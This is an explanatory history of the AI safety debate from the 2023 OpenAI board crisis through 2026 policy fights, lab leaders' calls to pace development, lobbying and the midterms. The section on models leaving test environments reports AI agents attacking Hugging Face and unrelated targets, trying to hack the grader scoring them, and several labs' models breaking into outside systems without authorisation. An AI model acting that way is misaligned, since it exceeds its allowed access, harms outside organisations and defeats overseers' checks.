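Safety did play a part, as one of the subjects on which directors felt misled. Toner said in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In a 2025 deposition, Sutskever described a 52-page memo in which he had accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. He also testified that the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic after Altman's dismissal, which makes the investors' suspicions easier to understand.

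Whatever its reasons, the board had tested whether a non-profit could overrule a company of that size. It had the legal power, but it lost within a week because the staff and the main investor could take the business elsewhere.

### Oxford, OpenAI's safety team and the Trump campaign

Oxford closed Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024. New Humanist links the closure to a scandal over a 1996 email in which Bostrom made a racist claim about intelligence. He apologised for the email when it resurfaced in early 2023. The university referred only to a review of "the best structures for conducting our academic research". The institute's farewell account described years of friction with the philosophy faculty, which had frozen its hiring and fundraising in 2020. Neither the email nor FTX's collapse can have started that conflict, although both made the institute harder to defend.

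OpenAI's long-term safety team broke up a month later. The company had created it in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people, and had promised it a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI moved the remaining researchers into other groups. Leike went to Anthropic to do similar work, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, which raised $1 billion within months. Investors were evidently still willing to fund safety research if it gave them a chance to own the resulting AI.

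That summer, several of the industry's richest figures backed Donald Trump for president. New Humanist names Musk, Andreessen and Andreessen's business partner Ben Horowitz. The two venture capitalists said they objected to the Biden administration's treatment of cryptocurrency, its proposed tax on unrealised gains and its approach to AI. Andreessen later claimed officials had told him the government would allow only a few large AI companies to exist. The Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI.

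Accelerationism does not explain Musk's part in this alliance. In 2024 he still put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 10 to 20 percent, and he supported California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, which Andreessen's firm fought. He had many other reasons to want Trump to win. After the election, though, Trump gave responsibility for AI to people who shared Andreessen's view. He made Sacks his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Sriram Krishnan, a partner at Andreessen's firm, a senior policy adviser.

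### Governments change their words

At the end of 2023 American officials still spoke cautiously about AI. Commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department was setting up the American AI Safety Institute, rejected e/acc by name at a defence forum that December. "You can't break things when you're talking about AI", she said. The Free Press quoted her remarks as proof that accelerationists were losing in Washington.

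Fourteen months later, in February 2025, the new vice-president, JD Vance, spoke in Paris at the third summit in the series that had begun at Bletchley. He said he had come to discuss "AI opportunity" instead of AI safety, and that "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". His predecessor, Kamala Harris, had wanted in 2023 to add everyday injustices to the list of dangers, whereas Vance presented worrying about safety as the danger. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the closing declaration, which about 60 countries, including China, supported.

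Three days after Vance's speech, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers had created it in 2023 "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government elected in 2024, now emphasised weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. But Kyle also said its work would not change. He was largely right, since in July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million programme of research on keeping advanced AI under control.

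Raimondo's successor, Howard Lutnick, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", he announced, although they had always been voluntary. The staff were still to test whether models could help someone mount a cyber-attack or make a biological weapon, but Lutnick also told them to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

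In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. It described the country as being in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, whereas the governments at Bletchley had promised to cooperate. The plan's first recommendations were to remove regulations, but later in the plan the administration called for research into how AI systems reach their outputs, tests of frontier models for national security risks, and screening of customers who order synthetic DNA.

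Britain and the United States continued to study several of the catastrophes they had discussed in 2023, especially those that an enemy might cause deliberately, but American leaders no longer saw such risks as a reason to build more slowly. Work in the laboratories where officials tested models had changed less than someone who read only the speeches would think.

### Five explanations

The FTX scandal explains the cancelled grants and the break-up of Effective Ventures, and partly explains why investors were so quick to blame effective altruists for Altman's removal. It cannot explain the whole decline, because the open letter calling for a pause, the statement on extinction and the Bletchley summit all came after the fraud was public. Most voters had also never heard of effective altruism. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* estimates that only 1 to 3 percent of Americans really knew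 what it was, and finds no dramatic increase between May 2022 and October 2023. The scandal probably mattered most among the few thousand people who ran, funded or reported on AI companies, where "EA" became an insult that could discredit a board.

Commercial stakes explain what happened inside the companies much better. Before ChatGPT, a board that slowed OpenAI down would have disappointed some investors. A year later, such a board threatened Microsoft's $13 billion investment and the personal fortunes of hundreds of employees. The same pressure helps explain why a safety team had trouble getting the computing power it was promised, and why investors embraced a philosophy that had begun as a joke. Hendrycks told Dodds that the board crisis showed competition would shape AI's development more than any ideology. Yet the stakes were already large in May 2023, when the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind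 and Anthropic signed the statement on extinction, and Anthropic raised billions of dollars while advertising its caution. Delay seems to have become very expensive, but companies could still talk about danger without losing money.

Rivalry with China became much more prominent in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones at a reported fraction of their training cost. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a single day. Vance spoke two weeks later, and the Action Plan's language of racing and dominance is hard to imagine without a rival. But the Biden administration had already restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, a month before FTX collapsed, and it kept those restrictions while promoting AI safety. Fear of China was therefore compatible with promoting either safety or speed, and it explains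 how the Trump administration justified speed better than why it chose speed. It had nothing to do with the closure at Oxford, and no one involved in Altman's dismissal cited it.

Partisan realignment best explains the abrupt change in Washington. Within 18 months the Commerce Department went from condemning e/acc to promising innovators freedom from standards, and the main change in that time was the party in power. Safety advocates had helped to make their cause look Democratic. New Humanist notes that the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that received $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023, played a key part in drafting Biden's executive order, and that Open Philanthropy also paid the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in senior political positions. Once Biden had signed the order, Republicans had a reason to oppose it whatever they thought about the risk of extinction.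 This explanation doesn't account for Britain, where a centre-left government also dropped the word "safety", perhaps to stay on good terms with Washington. It is also incomplete for the Republicans, since nearly all their senators voted in July 2025 to let states keep regulating AI.

Another explanation is that no disaster happened. The six months of the proposed pause ended in September 2023 with no pause and no catastrophe, and hundreds of millions of people grew used to chatbots that were often useful and sometimes foolish. Politicians find it difficult to keep demanding sacrifices to prevent a danger that voters cannot see. But there had been no disaster in early 2023 either, when alarm was growing fastest, so the absence of one can explain why the alarm faded but not the timing. Of the five explanations, only this one bears on whether the danger was real, and it is weak evidence. Most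 people who feared a catastrophe expected it to come from systems far more capable than those of 2023 or 2024, so they and the sceptics would both have predicted two quiet years. The other four explanations concern changes in who controlled the pace of development and what they stood to lose by slowing down, and none of those changes was a reason to think a catastrophe less likely.

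## Why did the dispute return to the centre of politics in 2026?

Warnings about AI had been easy to ignore until the summer of 2026, when AI models began breaking into real organisations' computer systems. Campaigners had already spent almost a year trying to revive public concern. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that developers cannot reliably choose the goals of the systems they train, and that a superintelligence pursuing its own goals would kill everyone. They wanted governments to halt development by treaty.

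A month later the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The institute's 2023 letter had asked for a six-month pause, but this ban had no end date. Bengio and Wozniak signed both, and Hinton, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry joined them on the new statement. The coalition was now much broader, but no frontier AI company accepted a ban.

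### Models that left their test environments

Anthropic's Mythos models alarmed the American government because they were good at attacking software. In June 2026 the White House banned Mythos 5 and another advanced model, Fable 5, for a couple of weeks (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). It had to rely on export-control law because the United States had no safety law specific to AI. Officials feared that users could get round the models' cybersecurity safeguards and misuse them, which is a different danger from a model acting on its own.

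The other danger appeared in July, when a group of OpenAI's agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes how the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. He concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal.

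Other companies then disclosed incidents of their own. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models entered outside systems without authorisation, and says that Meta's models had also reached beyond their test environment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had told its models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

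A sceptic can reasonably blame whoever set up those tests. Anthropic blamed the models too, because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. The incidents are good evidence that current models will sometimes break into systems nobody asked them to touch, but much weaker evidence that a model would try to control or destroy humanity. Still, by August 2026 sceptics could no longer say, as they could in 2023, that no such incident had ever happened.

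### A resignation, and colleagues who agreed with it

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic and was leaving the industry. He had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly", he wrote, accusing both of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*), though he did not claim it was fake. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners", he said in an interview with Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. He argued that researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies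 should not be making this decision alone.

His posts had reached 100 million people by 10 September, according to the Associated Press's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Three days later, the blogger paddo reported 169 million views in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI received in 2024.

Leike had also accused his employer of neglecting safety, so the accusation alone doesn't explain the difference. This time a senior colleague who was staying at the company agreed in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on aligning AI with human intentions, replied on 9 September that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

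Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement that nobody can check, and it deserves less weight than his account of the work he runs. Still, he gave a deadline while employed, which is a change from 2023. That year the laboratory heads signed a statement on extinction that gave no date, and Hinton spoke freely only after he had left Google.

Other insiders had been moving towards similar views. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July 1,134 people working at AI laboratories put their names to a letter that urged the government to develop ways of controlling how fast AI advances. In the week of Coxon's resignation, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling up at maximum speed.

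### What the chief executives asked for

Amodei published his essay on Saturday 12 September. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he had written 38 pages in January on the danger that superhuman AI would do civilisation-level damage. In the September essay, he asked the industry to improve its models more slowly and gave two reasons.

Amodei was concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. He thought this had made progress drastically faster since about the start of summer, and that progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. He was also concerned about the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars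 in damage. The forecast period ends in September 2027, which makes the forecast easier to judge than most warnings about AI, although a year without such an attack would not prove him wrong because he said only that it could happen.

His plan had three steps:

- **Outside evaluators.** Each frontier AI company would give a team from a body such as METR, an independent evaluation group, the kind of access its own employees have. The evaluators would examine training as well as finished models and report incidents, much as supervisors sit inside some banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step whatever its rivals did.
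- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Because competitors who agree to hold back may break antitrust law, Amodei asked Washington for a waiver.
- **Coordination with other governments.** The United States and its allies would try to reach agreement with authoritarian states, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify that those states complied.

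The only unconditional promise was about inspection. It did not require Anthropic to train its next model more slowly, and Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training.

He also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. The models of that time could not deceive people or carry out cyber-attacks to any serious degree, so he thought researchers would have learned little from extra time with them. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he believed that even a year or two more to study them could greatly reduce the risk. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of inconsistency, but it means waiting to slow down until the models are capable of harm, which leaves less room for mistakes.

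Altman agreed the same day and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", he wrote in a post quoted by ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He identified international coordination as the part where the companies would need the government's help. Musk, the only one of the three who had signed the 2023 letter, also agreed, though Stanciuc reports no matching commitment from him. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also indicated support.

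### Three days of reaction

On Sunday 13 September reporters asked Trump about the proposal at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland. "Whoever wins with AI wins", he said. He conceded that guardrails were possible but complained that "negative forces" were raising things that would not happen. Writing on X, David Sacks, his former AI czar and still an adviser, told the companies that they were free to slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

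On Monday investors sold shares in the companies that supply the AI industry. Nvidia closed down 3.3 percent, and the memory chip makers Micron and Sandisk fell about 5 percent, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, lost 10 percent in Tokyo. But Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which buy the chips, were all rising that morning, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*. The analyst Gil Luria told her that if progress slowed, such companies could stop building data centres and collect the returns on those they already had.

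Caution about AI may have contributed to the fall, but the figures don't show precisely how much. Oil had passed $108 a barrel, and investors were expecting the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates. 第一财经's *AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元* (2026), a Chinese business report, puts Nvidia's loss in market value that day at $176.6 billion, less than half of what the company had gained on a single day in August. More than half of Nvidia's fall from its early-September peak had come before Amodei's essay. Luria doubted that anyone was slowing down, since no laboratory had announced a halt to training.

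In a series of posts on Monday, Trump called the idea that AI would take over the world or destroy humanity a "HOAX" and himself the "Hoax Buster". He said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. In *I am the Hoax Buster*, Basu (2026) notes that Trump put the warnings in the same category as the Russia investigation and his own impeachments.

Trump then telephoned Jensen Huang, who was on stage in Los Angeles at the All-In Summit, a conference run by the hosts of Sacks's podcast. Huang put him on speakerphone, and Trump assured thousands of executives and investors that "the robots will not be taking over". Huang agreed that there was too much alarmism. He was gentler than Trump about Coxon, whose courage he praised, but said the panic had created a false choice between rapid innovation and safety.

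By Tuesday the Defense Department had joined in. An account belonging to its technology office posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, an under secretary, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology, as Scribner reports.

### The administration's case

Trump's strongest argument is that the United States leads in AI, that this lead will determine which country dominates, and that limits on American companies would let China take it. He said of the campaign against AI and data centres that "the only one that is happy about it is China". The Chinese laboratory Z.AI raised another $5 billion that same weekend, which was some evidence for his worry. If American companies slowed down alone, they could not make Chinese companies do the same.

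Amodei accepts much of this. He wants to keep export controls on advanced chips, and he argues that coordinated pacing need not make the United States lose its lead. The argument about China therefore applies mainly to his second step, which would limit American progress before any agreement with Beijing. It is a weak objection to letting outside evaluators into laboratories and no objection to negotiating with China. The two men's factual disagreement is about how large the lead is and how much of it a slowdown would use up, and neither gave a worked estimate.

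Trump also called the danger a hoax, which is a separate claim about whether the risk exists, and he offered much less support for it. He pointed out that people who warned about AI had also warned about climate change, which he considers a hoax. He also boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. A government that withdraws a model because of its cyber abilities accepts that AI can be dangerous, even if it doubts that robots will take over.

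Sacks bases his case on his opponents' motives. He says a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" of former Biden officials and organisations linked to effective altruism is pushing for rules that would handicap American companies. In the week of Coxon's resignation, he and his co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season and to the growing competitive threat that open-source AI poses to companies like Anthropic.

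### Effective altruism becomes a political enemy

In 2023 investors used "EA", short for effective altruism, as an insult, but officials rarely used the term. By September 2026 it was appearing in government publicity. *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes an administration casting effective altruists as the enemy. An internal White House memo reportedly accused the movement of "putting shrimp over families", mocking its concern for animals.

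The label "effective altruist" fits some of its targets. *Time* magazine found deep ties to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and funders. But Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, have not called themselves effective altruists, and nobody would describe Musk or Nadella as one. The attack also does not address the arguments that Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei made that month. They were talking about people now alive, and someone who rejected effective altruism entirely could share their fears.

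The philosopher Peter Singer, whose essay on a child drowning in a pond helped inspire the movement, replied in October with *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Singer, 2026). He points to $1.4 billion that donors have directed through GiveWell to charities expected to save more than 340,000 lives. This is a good defence of that giving, but it has no bearing on whether AI companies should slow down. Singer also credits effective altruists with inspiring the laboratory leaders' call for pacing. Sacks alleges much the same influence but considers it sinister.

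### An accord that required nothing

Two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed a document about controlling it. On 29 September he gathered technology executives at the White House for an Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signers included Amodei, Musk, Huang, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. They agreed that companies training frontier models should have four layers of control:

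1. Internal controls would monitor what models can do and how well they are aligned, and would stop them hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team would check that those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator would check them again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board would receive the reports and make sure that someone fixed the problems.

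The accord created no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves. The signers acknowledged that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks congratulated the companies on accepting responsibility for safety. The third layer resembles Amodei's first step, though he had asked for evaluators who work inside the company continuously. The accord contains nothing like the limits on speed he wanted.

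On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). In official American usage, the phrase now covers any AI, including existing chatbots. Campaigners who want to ban superintelligence mean something that does not yet exist, so they will have to explain the difference to officials.

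Policy towards China was just as mixed. Around a state visit by Xi Jinping in September, the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Trump then rejected calls to cooperate with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Altman had said such cooperation was where the companies needed the government's help.

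### Pressure from people who wanted more

In the autumn, people who thought the companies were too reckless also attacked them. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), addressed to employees who had joined hoping to make AI safer. His advice contradicts Anthropic's founding theory that careful people do the most good by working at the frontier.

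On 18 November the Center for AI Safety released a statement that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". The signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) describes signers ranging from safety researchers to accelerationists. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

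People could sign the statement for incompatible reasons. A safety researcher may want Anthropic to stop building AI, while an accelerationist may only want it to stop moralising. The statement is good evidence that Anthropic had lost the trust of people on several sides, but it gives little reason to think they agreed about what any company should do next.

In another essay that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes it can be built safely. He proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on speed to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier more generally. Anthropic had by then begun working with embedded evaluators.

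Amodei also admits that his strategy involves a tension, because a company can pull its rivals towards better practices more strongly when it is ahead of them, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He and Bengio agree about much of the danger. They differ over whether Anthropic's good example outweighs the acceleration the company causes, and nobody can observe how the industry would have behaved without it.

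Then on 24 November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. That last point matters because most of the year's incidents began during tests, before or apart from any sale to customers.

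### Who gained from the warnings?

Critics of the companies suspect that the warnings are marketing or an attempt at regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to protect established firms from competition. Coxon is the hardest case for them to explain. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he resigned two months before his stock options would have vested. He also left the industry, so he had no rival laboratory to promote. Although he gained a great deal of attention, his sacrifice is strong evidence that he believed what he wrote, but sincere people are often mistaken.

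Amodei had more to gain. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, welcomes the warning about a commercial race but points out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares. The leading company benefits when everyone has to slow down. Antitrust law exists to prevent arrangements such as competitors agreeing to improve their products more slowly, however good their reason. A chief executive who calls his product dangerously powerful is also advertising its power to customers.

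But the warnings also hurt Amodei, because they angered a president whose government had already banned two of Anthropic's models and whose Pentagon had tried to label the company a security risk. He was publishing research on the dangers of AI in 2016, and his long essay of January 2026 came well before the election season, so a "psyop" timed for the midterms is a poor explanation for his warnings. It would also be odd for a company to volunteer for outside inspection if it knew its warnings were false.

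The administration's arguments conflict. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", while Sacks accused the same people of seeking rules that would entrench them. Regulation can't be expected to do both. The technology analyst Dan Ives predicted instead that Meta and other developers would use a slowdown by Anthropic and OpenAI to catch up. That is likely if only the leaders slow down, but regulatory capture is the greater danger if a law binds every developer. The outcome therefore depends on details that Amodei's first essay left open.

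Sacks also argued that the companies feared lawsuits, because they would face "massive product-liability exposure" if a model caused a seriously damaging cyber-attack. He may well be right, but a company fears that liability only if it thinks such an attack could happen, so this argument weakens the claim that the danger is invented.

Altman's record is the hardest to reconcile with his words. OpenAI had fallen behind Anthropic and would have gained time from a general slowdown. At the end of September, he said OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", while the company reportedly sought at least $30 billion from private investors. That same day, it launched a new personal assistant and a range of more autonomous products. While he was speaking at the launch, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings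 months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

In 2023 the heads of the main laboratories endorsed a warning that required nothing of them and ignored a request to pause. In September 2026 they accepted the principle of slowing down, and Anthropic allowed some outside scrutiny, but none of them announced that it would stop or delay training a model while its rivals continued. Coxon had explained such behaviour when he resigned, saying that each company believed someone else would move faster if it stopped.

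## Who pays for each side, and what do voters want?

Companies that build AI have far more money than the people who want them to slow down, but they spend nearly all of it on construction and very little on politics. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, which now includes Musk's xAI, planned to invest up to $828 billion in 2026. Not all of this is for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses and SpaceX builds rockets. Four of the five invested more in the third quarter than their operations brought in. They need their new data centres to earn money soon, so a slowdown in AI would hurt them whatever their executives believe about catastrophe.

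The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It committed $168 million to this work in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (Coefficient Giving, 2026). Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. Coefficient is hurrying because it thinks AI may transform the world within a few years, and because it wants organisations to be ready for a possible wave of new donations. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports more than $1 billion for all causes in 2025, about a third of it for AI safety.

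The five companies' planned investment was about 800 times Coefficient's expected spending on AI safety. That ratio is a much better measure of each side's ability to build than of its ability to persuade. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient committed $352 million to AI safety, more than four times what AI super PACs spent on that year's congressional elections. David Sacks is therefore right that the safety movement is well funded, at least by the standards of political campaigns. But most of Coefficient's money pays for research and training, which may never influence a vote in Congress.

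Eleven technology, social media and AI companies and their trade associations spent $20 million on lobbying between January and March 2026 (Issue One, *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic together spent a record $3.17 million in the second quarter, and Anthropic alone spent more than Nvidia (Stan, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, 2026). Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). Spending jumped that quarter as both parties criticised the industry and regulation became more likely (Project On Government Oversight, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, 2026). These totals can't all be counted as accelerationist spending, because Anthropic supports some rules that other companies oppose.

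### What the two super PAC networks wanted

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Leading the Future, the first large network of AI super PACs, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Its biggest donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The network wanted light regulation and pre-emption, meaning a national rule that overrides state laws. It also set out to punish lawmakers who promoted state rules (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*).

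Cryptocurrency companies had tested this approach in 2024, when they built a huge fund, spent it against candidates who favoured regulation, and rewarded friendly politicians in both parties. A network like this does not need to win every race, because legislators who fear becoming the next target may drop a bill before anyone spends money against them.

Public First, which wanted stronger safeguards, launched a few months later to counter Leading the Future. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. By March 2026, Anthropic had given $20 million to an associated non-profit, Public First Action, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic prohibited the use of its donations on elections. That restriction is weaker than it seems, because a gift that covers a group's other costs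 can free other donors' money for campaigns.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million before the midterms to super PACs and to "dark money" groups, which do not disclose their donors. It treats the donors as a single interest, "Big AI". That is partly fair, because a handful of rich companies and people financed both networks, but the label obscures how much of the money the networks spent fighting each other.

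### The 2026 midterms

AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats, according to Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. More than a quarter of that went to the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District. One candidate, state legislator Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on the safety of frontier AI. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge gives a lower combined total of $21.3 million. Bores came second to Micah Lasher.

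Leading the Future defeated its target, Bores, which may have frightened other legislators. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result doesn't show that voters objected to Bores's views on AI. It also doesn't show that money decides elections, because the side that spent nearly twice as much lost.

Both networks then became more cautious. By late October, according to Sledge, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. Sam Altman, whose company's president was one of the network's main donors, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

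The industry spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other competitive general election race. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican candidate, Darline Graham. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, puts the figure at nearly $4.1 million, including money for Graham's primary runoff. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline," won the election.

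Public First described the results as "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but its own record was mixed. In Colorado's 8th District, it spent $600,000 against the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans, who lost to Manny Rutinel. In Alabama's 2nd District, it had spent $960,000 to help the Republican Rhett Marques win his primary, and he then lost to a Democrat. Democrats won control of Congress that night, and most Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost. A candidate's party seems to have mattered more than which AI network paid for the ads.

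### How safe seats inflate a win rate

Super PACs often advertise the share of their candidates who won. A committee that backs 90 certain winners and loses all ten of its close races can claim a 90 percent success rate without having changed any result.

White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn't*, examines the election record of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that AI donors imitated. Fairshake told an industry newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. By White's count, it won all 74 races where its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million it spent supported candidates who lost.

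White's *Election results* classifies a race as competitive if forecasters rate it a toss-up or only leaning towards one party. By the morning after the election, crypto and AI super PACs had backed the losing side in nine of the 12 competitive races with a known result. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. But more than $64 million of the losing money went to crypto's failed attempt to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate, so these totals are little guide to the effect of AI money in particular.

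Competitive races are the right place to look for the influence of campaign money, but a funded candidate's defeat does not prove that the money had no effect. Donors may choose candidates who are already in trouble, and a national swing can outweigh heavy advertising. Spending on safe seats can also help an industry, because a member of Congress who was sure to win may still be grateful for the support.

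### Data centres, jobs and extinction

Voters gave their clearest verdict on AI in ballot measures on data centres, rejecting the facilities in 40 of 41. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, also credits anger about data centres with helping Democrats win. These votes were about buildings, which a resident might have opposed because of electricity prices, noise or dislike of the company.

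Rick Claypool of the campaign group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people despised the data centres. He also mentioned AI systems "that no one asked for", which their makers say will automate jobs "and maybe kill us all". A candidate could appeal to people with any of these complaints, so nobody can tell from a vote for Andrews whether the voter feared unemployment or human extinction, or just wanted a Democrat.

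Polls can show which of these worries voters have only if they ask about each one. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Half were more concerned and only 10 percent were more excited. That is strong evidence of unease, but respondents could have been concerned about jobs, cheating in schools or anything else.

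In a survey that autumn, the Future of Life Institute asked about superhuman AI, which is closer to what longtermists fear. Sixty-four percent of Americans thought it should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The institute was campaigning for a ban at the time, and its wording mentioned safety but not the possible drawbacks of a delay. People could agree without having thought much about the subject and without it affecting how they vote.

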